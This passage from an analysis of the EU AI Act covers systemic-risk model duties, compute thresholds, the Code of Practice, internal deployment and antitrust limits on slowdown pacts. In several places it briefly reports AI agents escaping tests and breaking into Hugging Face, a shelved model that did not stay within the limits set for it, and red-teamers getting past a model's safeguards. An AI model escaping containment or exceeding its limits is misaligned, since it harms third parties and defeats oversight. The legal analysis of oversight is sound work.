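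The two-week notification period can begin long before the model is finished. Pinsent Masons, citing the Act's recitals, points out that developers have to reserve chips well in advance, so they should know beforehand that a training run will cross the threshold. Early notice gives the Commission time to ask questions while the developer can still change its plans.

In a rebuttal, the provider has to prove its case with evidence about what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). A developer might show that an inefficient training run produced a model much weaker than expected for the compute it used. Article 52 does not suspend the provider's duties while the Commission considers the arguments.

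The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel of independent experts. The criteria, in Annex XIII, include the model's size, data, test results and number of users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The provider may ask for a reassessment six months after designation at the earliest, and must give new reasons.

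The fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP is an imperfect way to identify this class of models, because the class is meant to be relative to the frontier. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes the class as the most advanced models at a given time, plus any with an equivalent impact, and says that a handful of companies made such models at the time. As chips get cheaper, more developers pass the threshold with models that are nowhere near the frontier, while better training methods let others build capable models with less compute.

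Article 51 therefore requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and lets it add other indicators. The Commission does this through delegated acts, which are rules it writes itself under powers in the original law. The European Parliament or the member states' governments can block a delegated act within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The threshold was still 10^25 in the amended text of July 2026.

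### How a European model could cross the threshold

Developers often estimate training compute with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The model performs about two operations per parameter to process a token, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more per parameter. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and the calculation counts only these active parameters.

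Suppose a developer trains a model with 49 billion active parameters. Each token takes 6 × 49 billion, or 294 billion, operations. Dividing 10^25 by 294 billion gives about 34 trillion, so the model enters the class if the developer trains it on more tokens than that. A developer planning to use 40 trillion tokens knows from the start that the model will reach about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and has to notify the Commission.

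The formula can underestimate a model's compute because the Act counts the cumulative total. Under the Guidelines, this includes later stages such as reinforcement learning, and the compute used to generate synthetic training data. Training a model with 49 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes about 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Another 14% in later training would take it over the threshold.

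A European developer could afford to train a model with 10^25 operations. A chip that can perform 10^15 operations a second might achieve 40% of that speed in practice, so the training would take about 7 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, the final run would cost about $21 million, not counting salaries and failed experiments. The seven governments behind the EFAI laboratory are considering giving it 100 million chip-hours a year, enough for about 14 such runs. A gigafactory with the 100,000 chips that the Commission originally planned could complete one in about three days.

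The EUROPA consortium, which the Commission chose to develop an open model with more than 400 billion parameters, may soon cross the training-compute threshold. If the model uses 400 billion parameters for every token, it will cross after training on about 4.2 trillion tokens. If it uses a tenth of them, it can train on nearly 42 trillion tokens before crossing. If the model crosses the threshold, all the duties will apply to the consortium even if it publishes the weights.

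The stricter rules could therefore apply to European models as well as American and Chinese ones, even if the European models score far below the leaders. The example training run costs about a fiftieth of the $1.1 billion that Abecassis and colleagues projected for the leading run of 2026. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would probably exempt most European developers, and the example model would then need 340 trillion tokens to reach it. Whether that would be wise depends on whether models between the two thresholds are dangerous, which can't be determined from compute alone.

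### Companies that modify a model

Many more European companies will adapt existing models than train their own. Under the Guidelines, a company that modifies a model counts as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. If the company can neither find out nor estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 floating-point operations for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 for any other.

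If a manufacturer continued training the 49-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens of its own repair records, it would use about 3 × 10^20 FLOP by the same formula. That is 0.003% of the original compute if the model was right at the threshold. To become a provider, the manufacturer would have to train on more than 11 trillion tokens, which is more than any factory has in repair records.

A company that passes the limit by modifying an ordinary model has to document only its own changes and the data it added. If the original is a systemic-risk model, the company takes on all the duties of that class, including notification. The rule leaves a gap because a modification can make a model more dangerous while using little compute. Someone who removes a model's safeguards, for example, may stay under the limit and so not become its provider. The Act's rules on AI systems, or ordinary criminal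 law, might still apply to what that person does with the model.

### What Article 55 adds

Providers of systemic-risk models have four further duties, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces from the amended law.

They must evaluate the model with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which people or other AI systems deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Amazon's researchers did this when they found a way past Claude Fable 5's safeguards in June. The Act requires providers to look for such weaknesses themselves and to record what they try. State-of-the-art methods change, so tests that were good enough in 2025 may not satisfy the duty now.

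Providers must also assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, placing on the market or use. If a test shows that a model can help someone make a dangerous virus, for example, the provider has to act on the result. It might remove certain material from the training data, train the model to refuse, filter its answers or restrict who may use it. The article does not specify which measures to take or how much risk may remain afterwards.

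They must track and document serious incidents and report them, along with possible remedies, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities without undue delay. The Act defines serious incidents to include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

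The last duty is to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. The main worry is theft of the weights, since a thief could run the model without the filters its developer has put around it. For an open-weight model, this protection matters mostly before release.

Article 55 sets aims but does not specify methods. For example, it requires "adversarial testing", which a provider could spend an afternoon or six months on.

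### The Code of Practice as a procedure

The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills in most of the detail. Two of its chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for all providers. The Safety and Security chapter is only for those with systemic-risk models. Companies choose whether to sign. Those that do follow roughly this procedure:

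1. The provider writes a framework, a document that describes how it will assess and reduce systemic risks in its models, when it will test them, and who in the company is responsible. It gives the AI Office a copy and reviews the framework at least once a year.
2. It identifies the risks. Four are compulsory: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; help with cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The provider must look for others too.
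3. For each compulsory risk it defines tiers, which are measurable levels of danger based mainly on what a model can do. At least one must be a tier that the model has not yet reached.
4. It tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm could be. Independent external evaluators test it as well.
5. It compares the results with the tiers, allows a margin for error, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. It goes ahead only if it is.
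6. It sends the AI Office a model report, with the test results, the safeguards and the reasons for going ahead, by the time it places the model on the market. It can have up to 15 more working days if it sends an interim report first.
7. After release it watches how people use the model, updates the report and reports serious incidents.

A provider might define a lower cyber tier for models that can exploit publicly known flaws, and an upper tier for models that can find new flaws in well-defended systems and exploit them without help. Its framework might allow general release in the lower tier but limit release in the upper tier to selected defenders. If tests put a new model in the upper tier, the provider could restrict access, as Anthropic did with Mythos, or add safeguards and test again. If neither made the risk acceptable, it would have to hold the model back.

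The commitment to hold back a model is the strongest part of the chapter, but the provider decides how much risk is acceptable. Two companies could test equally dangerous models and reach opposite decisions without either breaking its own framework. The Code limits this freedom by requiring the provider to set the risk tiers in advance and justify them. A company that moved a tier to suit a finished model would have to explain the change to the AI Office. The Office does not approve models before release, but it can use its legal powers afterwards if it finds the reasons unconvincing.

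A provider can also skip external evaluation if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the provider has searched early and openly for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception was reasonable in 2025, when few people could do the work. It would become harder to defend if Europe developed the testing industry that Pataki recommends.

Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code sets specific deadlines. A provider has two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as theft of the weights, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. Each deadline runs from when the provider learns that its model was involved, so a provider that monitors its models poorly may discover an incident late and still meet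 the deadline for reporting it.

The chapter exempts a model from the security commitments if someone has already published the weights of a more capable one, because a thief could download those instead. In the Korean ministry's August comparison, several open-weight models scored well above the best European model. A European developer of a systemic-risk model might therefore have to test it for dangers but not meet the Code's standard for securing it, although Article 55's general cybersecurity duty would still apply.

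A company that does not sign the Code still has every duty in Articles 53 and 55. It must show the Commission by other adequate means that it complies, which could be more work because it has to defend its own method. The Code is meant to serve only until a European technical standard covers the same duties. A provider that follows the standard will then be presumed to comply, a presumption the Code does not give.

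### When the duties apply

The rules have taken effect in stages:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for models placed on the market from this date |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the duties and impose fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply |

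In the first year, providers of new models had to meet these duties, but the Commission could not yet use its powers, according to the timeline in SCAI's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

The European Commission (2025) confirmed in its questions and answers on the Act that providers have until August 2027 to comply for models they placed on the market before 2 August 2025. This extension covers DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, but not OpenAI's GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025. Most closed models from before the cutoff will probably be out of service by August 2027, so the deadline will matter more for open-weight models, which people can go on using for years. The Guidelines do not require providers to retrain models from before the cutoff where that is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden.

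### What the Commission can do to a provider

Articles 91 to 93 of the Act set out the Commission's powers over models. *Article 91* lets it ask a provider for the documentation the provider had to write, or for anything else needed to judge whether the provider complies. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Before the request is sent, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider.

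If documents are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, either to check compliance or to investigate a systemic risk. It may appoint independent experts to do this. It can request access through an API, as customers have, or deeper access, including to the source code. Evaluation is an important check because a provider can write reassuring documents about a dangerous model.

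Article 93 lets the European Commission ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can ask a provider to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". If the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

Providers can be fined for refusing requests made under these articles. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider that acted intentionally or negligently up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists the grounds as breaking the Act, withholding or falsifying information, ignoring a requested measure, and refusing access for an evaluation.

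The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could owe up to €1.5 billion, and Mistral, which expects €1 billion, could owe up to €30 million. A start-up with a turnover of €10 million could in principle owe €15 million, one and a half times its turnover. The Commission has to keep any fine proportionate, so a fine that large would be unlikely, but the maximum is still a much larger share of turnover for small providers.

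Recalling an open-weight model has little effect, because people keep the copies they have downloaded. Checks before release therefore matter more for these models than for closed ones.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act to simplify its rules. Press coverage focused on the delay for high-risk AI systems. The law postpones the rules until December 2027 for systems such as those employers use to choose job applicants, and until August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices.

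The delay does not apply to general-purpose models. The Omnibus leaves Articles 51 to 55, 91 to 93 and 101 unchanged, along with the dates for these models.

The Omnibus changes the Code's legal position by amending Article 56. It removes the Commission's power to approve a code by a formal act that gave it general validity across the EU. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. The law's recitals describe codes as having "limited legal effect", although providers can still rely on one that the Commission has found adequate. The amendment did not update Article 53, which still refers to an "approved" code.

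The Omnibus also makes some smaller changes that affect model developers. Providers may now process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct harmful bias in a model. A developer whose model goes into someone else's high-risk system must agree in writing what information and technical access it will supply, and can be fined if it doesn't once the high-risk rules apply. The Omnibus lowers some of the Act's maximum fines for medium-sized companies, but not the fines on model providers under Article 101.

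The larger change is that the AI Office now has sole responsibility for most products that developers build on their own models, even when different companies in the same group make the model and the product. For these products, it can inspect a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover until the company obeys. Articles 91 to 93 do not give it such inspection powers or daily penalties for the models themselves. The Office therefore has stronger powers over OpenAI's ChatGPT than over the GPT model it runs on.

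## Whether a slowdown changes the duties of model providers

A developer that slows down or stops keeps every duty it has under the AI Act. Essays, speeches and company pledges do not amend EU law. The European Parliament and Council can postpone duties by passing a new law, as they did for high-risk systems in the Digital Omnibus of 8 July 2026, but they did not change the duties on general-purpose models.

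Suppose a provider that has signed the Code of Practice announces on 1 September that it will pause training for two weeks. On 3 September it learns that one of its released models was involved in wrecking part of a power grid. It must still report this by 5 September. If it learned on 31 August that its next model would exceed 10^25 FLOP, it must also notify the Commission by 14 September, unless it has cancelled the training run.

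Pausing a training run can help a provider meet its Article 55 duty to reduce systemic risks, for example if engineers use the time to repair a leaky test environment. The provider still has to assess the risk and document its tests. Waiting two weeks and then resuming training would not, by itself, meet any of these duties.

The Act also does not limit how quickly developers can improve their models. In December 2023, while negotiators were finishing it, a Verfassungsblog article (2023) said that EU regulators faced a "pacing problem" because technology was moving faster than their rules. The Commission's first draft, from 2021, did not define general-purpose AI. The article named two possible responses, faster oversight or slower development, and the Act does very little to slow development. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, the Act sorts AI systems into four levels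 of risk and bans nine practices, such as social scoring. None of these bans restricts the pace of development. A company could release a far better model every month if it met its duties for each one.

A slowdown would make those duties easier to carry out and supervise. Testers would have more time with each model, and the rules would go out of date more slowly. The European Commission is already reviewing the 10^25 threshold, for example, and the new figure would last longer if development slowed.

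Advocates of a slowdown worry mostly about what happens inside the laboratory, before the public can use a model. Lawyers disagree about how far the Act applies at that stage.

### When the duties begin

Huijts, a competition lawyer at the firm Geradin Partners, argues that internal research models and testing before release are generally outside the Act. An incident in a controlled test could therefore fall outside the rules altogether. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, likewise says the Act regulates only models that developers place on the EU market.

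The European Commission starts much earlier. In its 2025 Guidelines, quoted by PPC Land, a model's life cycle begins "at the start of the large pre-training run", the long first stage of training. Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, seems to apply the same approach to incidents. In November, she was speaking about AI agents that had escaped from tests when she said companies always have to report an incident to the AI Office. She added that the office had received such reports, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. A cautious company might report an incident even if it didn't have to, so these reports do not prove that the companies were required to make them.

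The plainer text supports Huijts. Article 2(1), as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, applies the Act to providers that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" that comes before either event. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, reads this as excluding pre-training and the later stages of training, as long as nobody has deployed the model. The definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out unreleased research models and prototypes.

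The main text on the other side is Article 55(1)(b). Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* shows that it covers systemic risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of a model. The word "development" looks pointless if the article covers nothing before release. However, it could refer to developers' work on a model after release, so it does not settle the matter.

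The notification rule is better evidence for the Commission's view. Its two-week deadline can fall months before a model goes on sale, which would make little sense if the Act had no effect until then.

The two views are easier to reconcile for a model that the developer later releases in the EU. On release day the provider must be able to show that it has assessed and reduced the risks, including those that arose during development, so it has to start that work before release. Signatories of the Code explicitly promise to assess risks "along the entire model lifecycle". The Commission's power to enforce the duty before release is less certain, but a developer that ignored the duty would have nothing adequate to submit afterwards.

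A model that never goes on sale is harder to bring within the Act, because a company's own use of it may not be enough.

### Internal deployment

*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) covers this question in the most detail. Developers often use a model themselves long before they release it. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before its release, and Anthropic's staff worked with early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 while the company was still training it. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, estimated in 2026 that the best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones. If companies slowed their releases but not their research, as Musk suggested, that lead would grow.

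Pistillo's main argument that the Act covers such use goes as follows:

1. A company that gives its staff an unreleased model usually builds it into an AI system, with tools, permissions and access to the company's code.
2. Under the Act, supplying a system for the company's own use in the EU counts as putting it into service.
3. Under recital 97, a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service should be considered to have placed the model on the market.
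4. The duties on models therefore apply from the first internal use, even if the public never gets the model.

Recital 97 makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect anyone's rights. The European Commission says in its questions and answers on the Act that this exception does not cover systemic-risk models, so in its view frontier developers can't rely on it.

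The first of the argument's two weaknesses is geographical. If only staff in San Francisco use a model, it is hard to see how the company has put anything into service in the EU. Giving its Dublin office access to the model might count as doing so. Sending that office the results might also bring the company under the Act, which applies to foreign AI systems whose output is used in the EU, although that rule refers only to systems, not models.

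The other weakness is that the crucial third step comes from a recital. Recitals introduce an EU law and explain its purpose. Courts use them to interpret the law's articles, but they cannot override those articles, and Article 2(1) does not mention putting a model into service. Pistillo replies that leaving out internal general-purpose models would be absurd, because the Act would then cover a company's weaker internal systems but not its strongest. That is a good reason to want the wider reading, but it doesn't prove that the legislators chose it.

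Another, shorter argument relies on the Guidelines, which list a model used for internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market. The European Commission limits this to processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A model that writes much of the code for its developer's next product might qualify. Pistillo finds this argument less persuasive because it nearly erases the difference between placing a model on the market and using it internally.

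Developers might also try to rely on Article 2(6), which exempts models and systems that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research and development. The Act does not define scientific research, so Pistillo borrows from the EU's law on chemicals, which distinguishes it from product development by scale and purpose. Scientific research on a chemical takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than a tonne a year, while scaling up production in a pilot plant is product development. By analogy, a model that researchers train with a deliberate flaw to study that flaw would be exempt, but a model that helps its developer use chips more efficiently would not.

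Scale is a doubtful test of whether a project counts as scientific research, since the particle collider at CERN is both enormous and scientific. Purpose is not much clearer, because a discovery about how models learn can end up in next year's product. But the exemption in Article 2(6) requires research to be the only purpose. A frontier model that a company uses to write software, run experiments and train its successor has several purposes, so the exemption is unlikely to cover the models that worry people most.

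Christoph Winter, who edits a new legal commentary on these rules, thinks many of the most important provisions on general-purpose AI allow more than one reasonable reading (Institute for Law & AI, *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law*, 2026). This is clearly one of them. The wider reading is plausible for a systemic-risk model that staff in Europe use, but weak for one that stays in the United States. An American company can probably reduce its exposure to the Act by keeping an unreleased model away from its European offices, but this would not protect Europeans if the model escaped the company's control.

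### New models and new versions

A version that nobody outside the company has used can still belong to a model already on the market. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the Guidelines treat everything a provider later develops from the same large pre-training run as part of one model's life cycle, never as a new model. On this reading, a developer that gives a model already on sale another three months of reinforcement learning and tests the result is still working on the old model.

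The table shows what follows at each stage for a systemic-risk model. The middle column depends on the Guidelines, which do not bind the courts. A developer could argue that Article 2(8) should protect a much more capable version until that version is released.

| Stage | New version of a model already on the EU market | New model, not yet released |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Risk assessment, cybersecurity and up-to-date documentation apply | Notification applies, in the Commission's view, if the developer plans an EU release; other duties are disputed |
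| Use by the developer's own staff | The same duties apply | Disputed if staff in the EU use it; probably no duties if they don't |
| Testing | The same duties apply, and adversarial testing is itself a duty | Probably no duties before the first internal use; disputed afterwards |
| Serious incident | The provider must report it | Disputed |
| Release | The provider must update its documents and risk assessment | All the duties apply |
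| Cancelled release | Duties continue for the versions on sale | No duties arise from release; duties for any internal use remain disputed |

### The July attack on Hugging Face

According to ECO, more than 700 AI agents running on two OpenAI models broke into the Hugging Face platform in July 2026 while OpenAI was testing them. If the models were already on sale in the EU, or came from the same pre-training runs as models on sale, the Act applied throughout, so OpenAI had to assess during training whether they could carry out cyberattacks and take into account any use of them by its staff. The test was part of what the Act requires, since providers must look for dangerous abilities by trying to provoke them, but OpenAI also had to reduce the risks that the testing created.

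If the models were new and nobody had yet deployed them, even internally, Huijts is probably right that the test was outside the Act. Any later release would bring them under the Act, and OpenAI would then have to take account of what the test had revealed. If OpenAI's staff were already using the models when the test began, whether the Act covered the test depends on whether Pistillo's argument is correct and on where those staff worked.

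Article 2(8) does not exclude testing "in real world conditions", which the Act defines as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment. This exception could matter here because OpenAI's agents ended up in the real world. The definition fits an accident badly, since it describes a test planned to collect data and OpenAI had intended to keep its agents isolated, but a court could rule either way.

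Even where the duty to report clearly applies, it covers only serious incidents. A break-in at a software platform might not hurt anyone, do serious damage or disrupt critical infrastructure, although it could breach laws on fundamental rights, such as data protection, if the agents reached personal information. The Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches fits the attack better.

When the attack happened, OpenAI's duties had applied for almost a year, but the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August. It would have a stronger case for fining a breach that continued after that date, such as a report that was still missing, than for fining the attack itself.

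Other EU laws fill only part of the gap. Huijts looked at the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Act does little when the model is internal and not part of the regulated service. Laws against hacking and rules on compensation still apply, and Article 2(8) requires research and testing to comply with other EU law. These laws mostly help after damage has occurred, whereas Article 55 is meant to make developers prevent it.

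### The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI decided in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had not reliably stayed within the limits it was given in internal tests. As far as is known, it hurt nobody outside the company, which makes this case a cleaner test of the rules than the July attack.

OpenAI's duties depend mainly on how it made GPT-6.1. GPT-6 Astra went on sale in September. If GPT-6.1 comes from the same pre-training run, the Guidelines treat the two as one model, and shelving GPT-6.1 changes little. OpenAI must still keep the model's documentation up to date and assess its risks. What it learned about GPT-6.1's behaviour may also be evidence about GPT-6 Astra, which customers are using. The version number suggests that the two share a pre-training run but doesn't prove it.

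If GPT-6.1 is a new model, the case for applying the Act is weaker at each stage. At least in the Commission's view, OpenAI had to notify it during training, once OpenAI knew the model would cross the threshold, because OpenAI was planning a release at the time. Use by OpenAI's staff would trigger the other duties only if Pistillo's argument succeeds. The Act would not cover tests before any internal use. Once OpenAI cancelled the release, it no longer had to meet the duties that the release would have triggered.

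The Code might still apply to what OpenAI does with the model now. OpenAI has signed it, and signatories promise to develop, use or release a model only if they find the risks acceptable. A company that judged a model too unreliable for customers but kept using it to build the next one would have to explain why the risk was acceptable inside its own network. Closer monitoring or a smaller group of users, for example, could be a good reason. But if the Act does not cover the model, the promise is only voluntary.

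The Act therefore allows a provider to shelve a model, but shelving it doesn't prove that the provider has complied. Shelving removes the danger to customers but not the danger from internal use, where both of these cases began.

### Embedded evaluators and the evaluation the Code requires

Constantin said that much of what Amodei proposed in September had been EU law for a year, and that Amodei's essay did not mention Europe. The first point holds for adversarial testing, risk reduction and incident reports, but less so for embedded evaluators, who would have permissions close to those of the company's own risk staff.

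| | External evaluation under the Code | Amodei's embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| When | Mainly before release | All the time |
| What they examine | A particular model | Models, training methods and whether the company keeps its promises |
| Who learns the results | The company, and the AI Office through the model report | The company, and the public if the evaluators publish |
| When the company can do without them | If the model is at least as safe as one already evaluated, or a proper search finds no qualified evaluator | Whenever it ends the arrangement, until a law requires it |

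Virkkunen told reporters that the AI Act obliges the provider of a very capable model to use outside experts to test it. Article 55 requires evaluation and adversarial testing but does not explicitly require outside experts, so a provider could argue that its own staff can do the work. The requirement for outsiders comes from the Code. A company that hasn't signed the Code has no duty to use them, but it must show the Commission another adequate way of complying, as euaiact.com's *Article 55* confirms, and might find it hard to defend a method with no independent check.

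The same team could do both jobs if its members were qualified and independent enough. They would still have to test each new model and write up the results, because being on site does not by itself meet the Code's commitment. A company could not replace the external evaluation with a general statement that outsiders were monitoring it.

Embedded evaluators would add most where the Act is weakest, in overseeing unreleased models. They could examine a model when the company's staff began to use it, without first having to settle how recital 97 applies. If they saw agents escaping from a test, they could tell the public. However, they could not order the company to stop, and a company that disliked their findings could revoke their access. A legal duty to host them, which Amodei also wants, would prevent companies from doing that. The EU would need to amend the Act or pass another law to create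 this duty, because Article 55 does not require providers to give outsiders permanent access.

### Whether the acceptable-risk rule is a slowdown

Measure 4.2 of the Code, the commitment to proceed only at acceptable risk, is the closest the EU's rules come to requiring a slowdown. Pistillo quotes it as covering "the development, the making available on the market, and/or the use" of a model. A signatory that finds an unacceptable risk during training should therefore stop and address it before continuing.

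This amounts to a conditional slowdown, but it may not slow a developer much. Suppose a company releases a model every four months, and one model in three needs two extra months of work on its safeguards. Three releases then take 14 months instead of 12, so the company releases models about 14% more slowly. If its researchers keep working on the next model during those two months, the capabilities of its models may advance as fast as before.

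The rule has an advantage over a fixed speed limit, which would slow a harmless model and a dangerous one equally. Under the rule, delays grow if models become more dangerous faster than developers learn to control them, and shrink if safety research catches up. But each provider decides what risk it will accept, so the rule does not solve the prisoner's dilemma. A careful company that holds a model back may still lose customers to one that has set itself a looser standard.

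The Code also lists the ability to automate AI research among the possible sources of systemic risk. In the report on each model, signatories must describe how they have used it to develop or test other models. They must also describe how they intend to develop it over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. These disclosures let the AI Office learn something about automated research, mainly when a developer puts a model on the market, but they do not limit how fast the research goes.

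The Commission's own powers are further from a slowdown. It can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but this only affects that model's availability on the European market. The developer could still sell the model and train its successor elsewhere. The Commission can also require a provider to reduce a systemic risk after an evaluation has raised serious concern, which could conceivably include changing how the provider develops the model. Limiting the pace of development across the industry would go far beyond that and would need a new law.

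### Agreements between rivals

A company can slow down alone without breaching competition law, but agreeing with rivals to slow down could breach it. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition and may affect trade between member states. Its examples include agreements to limit "technical development". Courts will not enforce a prohibited agreement, and the European Commission can fine the companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover.

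In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. All three were able to exceed the legal standard, but they had agreed on the size of the tanks for the cleaning fluid. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the arrangement. An agreement by AI companies to limit how much their models improve each year would look uncomfortably similar. Unlike the carmakers, who held back a benefit to the public, the AI companies would say they were holding back a danger.

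The Commission has also allowed rivals to restrict what they sell. In a 1999 decision it let the makers of washing machines agree to stop producing and importing the least energy-efficient models. Customers lost some cheap machines but saved on electricity, and everyone gained from lower pollution. The Commission applied the exemption now in Article 101(3), which has four conditions:

1. The agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
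2. Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
3. The restriction is indispensable to achieving it.
4. The companies continue to compete over a substantial part of the products concerned.

The companies have to prove all four conditions. The third would probably be the hardest to prove for a common speed limit. If shared standards for testing and containing agents would make people equally safe, the companies would not need to limit their progress. Amodei's claim that no company can slow down alone would help them, but they would also need evidence that the standards were not enough. On the fourth condition, they could argue that they would still compete on price, reliability and service. But the agreement would restrict capability, which is a large part of what customers pay for.

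Huijts distinguishes cooperation on safety from coordination that limits output or protects the leading companies. He thinks carefully structured talks on common safety standards may be possible if they do not stop other companies from entering the market or growing. In practice, the leading developers could usually share a method for testing models or warn one another about a new way past safeguards. They could write a safety standard if the process were open and rivals could adopt the result on fair terms. They should not tell one another when they will release their next models, how many chips they will use or what they will charge, except where a safety measure depends on it.

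Mistral shows why Huijts's condition matters. If the leading companies agreed to limit the speed of AI development and pressed Mistral to observe the limit, they would be keeping a smaller rival from catching up. An agreement that applied only above a high level of capability would be easier to defend and more useful to a region that is behind.

The antitrust waiver that Amodei wants from the US government would protect the companies only from American law. Article 101 applies to agreements made abroad if the companies carry them out in the EU or the agreements have substantial effects there, and nearly all the leading developers sell to Europeans. If the waiver only allowed the companies to coordinate, they could not tell the Commission that they had no choice. They would have a stronger defence if a law forced them to slow down, although a foreign law might not be enough.

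The EU has no general power to waive Article 101 for an industry, but the Commission can give companies written guidance on a new kind of agreement or formally decide that Article 101 does not apply to it. Either would suit talks on safety standards. For a binding limit on the pace of AI development, it would be cleaner for the EU to set the limit by law, because companies would then be obeying a rule made by elected politicians, and rivals could challenge it in court.

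### Unreleased models under American state laws

California regulates unreleased frontier models whether or not they count as being on the market, a question the EU left open. Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the "internal use" of their frontier models, as Pistillo notes. They must also send summaries of these assessments to the state's emergency services office, normally every three months.

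The law is narrower in other ways. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incidents developers must report are mostly those that have injured someone or caused a catastrophe. An attack like the one on Hugging Face in July might not qualify, unless the model had deceived its developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. California's law clearly covers internal use, while the EU's rules define incidents more broadly but may not cover the model involved.

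New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state amended it to follow California's law closely, so it should treat internal use similarly. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Neither state limits the pace of development.

A company that sells in Europe and is large enough for California's law already has to write an assessment of its internal use. If the wider reading of the AI Act prevailed, most of the extra work for such a company would be extending that assessment to cover the EU's broader list of risks.

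## Whether a region that builds little can enforce rules on those that build

Most of the developers that California's law covers have their headquarters there. The European Commission has to enforce the AI Act mostly against companies on other continents, and politicians in Brussels disagree about whether it can.

Von der Leyen thinks a region that builds little AI can enforce rules on those that build it. In September she told the European Parliament that the AI Act gives Europe the standing to lead international work on the dangers of AI, Help Net Security reported. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said that Europe welcomes AI services if they fully comply with its law, and that compliance is a legal duty, according to Ekonomist.

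Euronews described sceptics in the Parliament who doubt that Europe can enforce its rules on the leading developers, because those developers are based elsewhere. The people who decide how to train and test a model answer to other governments, and they may be able to do without European customers if Europe asks for too much. Whether the sceptics are right depends mainly on how much a developer would lose by refusing to comply.

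### How market access gives the EU power

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's ability to set rules that foreign companies then follow. With an AI model, it would work like this:

1. A foreign provider wants to sell its model in the EU, so it appoints a representative there and accepts the AI Act's duties.
2. The AI Office asks how the provider meets those duties, and can test the model if the answers are not good enough.
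3. If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine the provider or restrict the model's sale in the EU.
4. The provider compares the cost of complying with the cost of a fine or of losing its European customers.
5. If complying is cheaper, it changes what it does. If a separate European version would be more trouble than it is worth, it makes the change everywhere.

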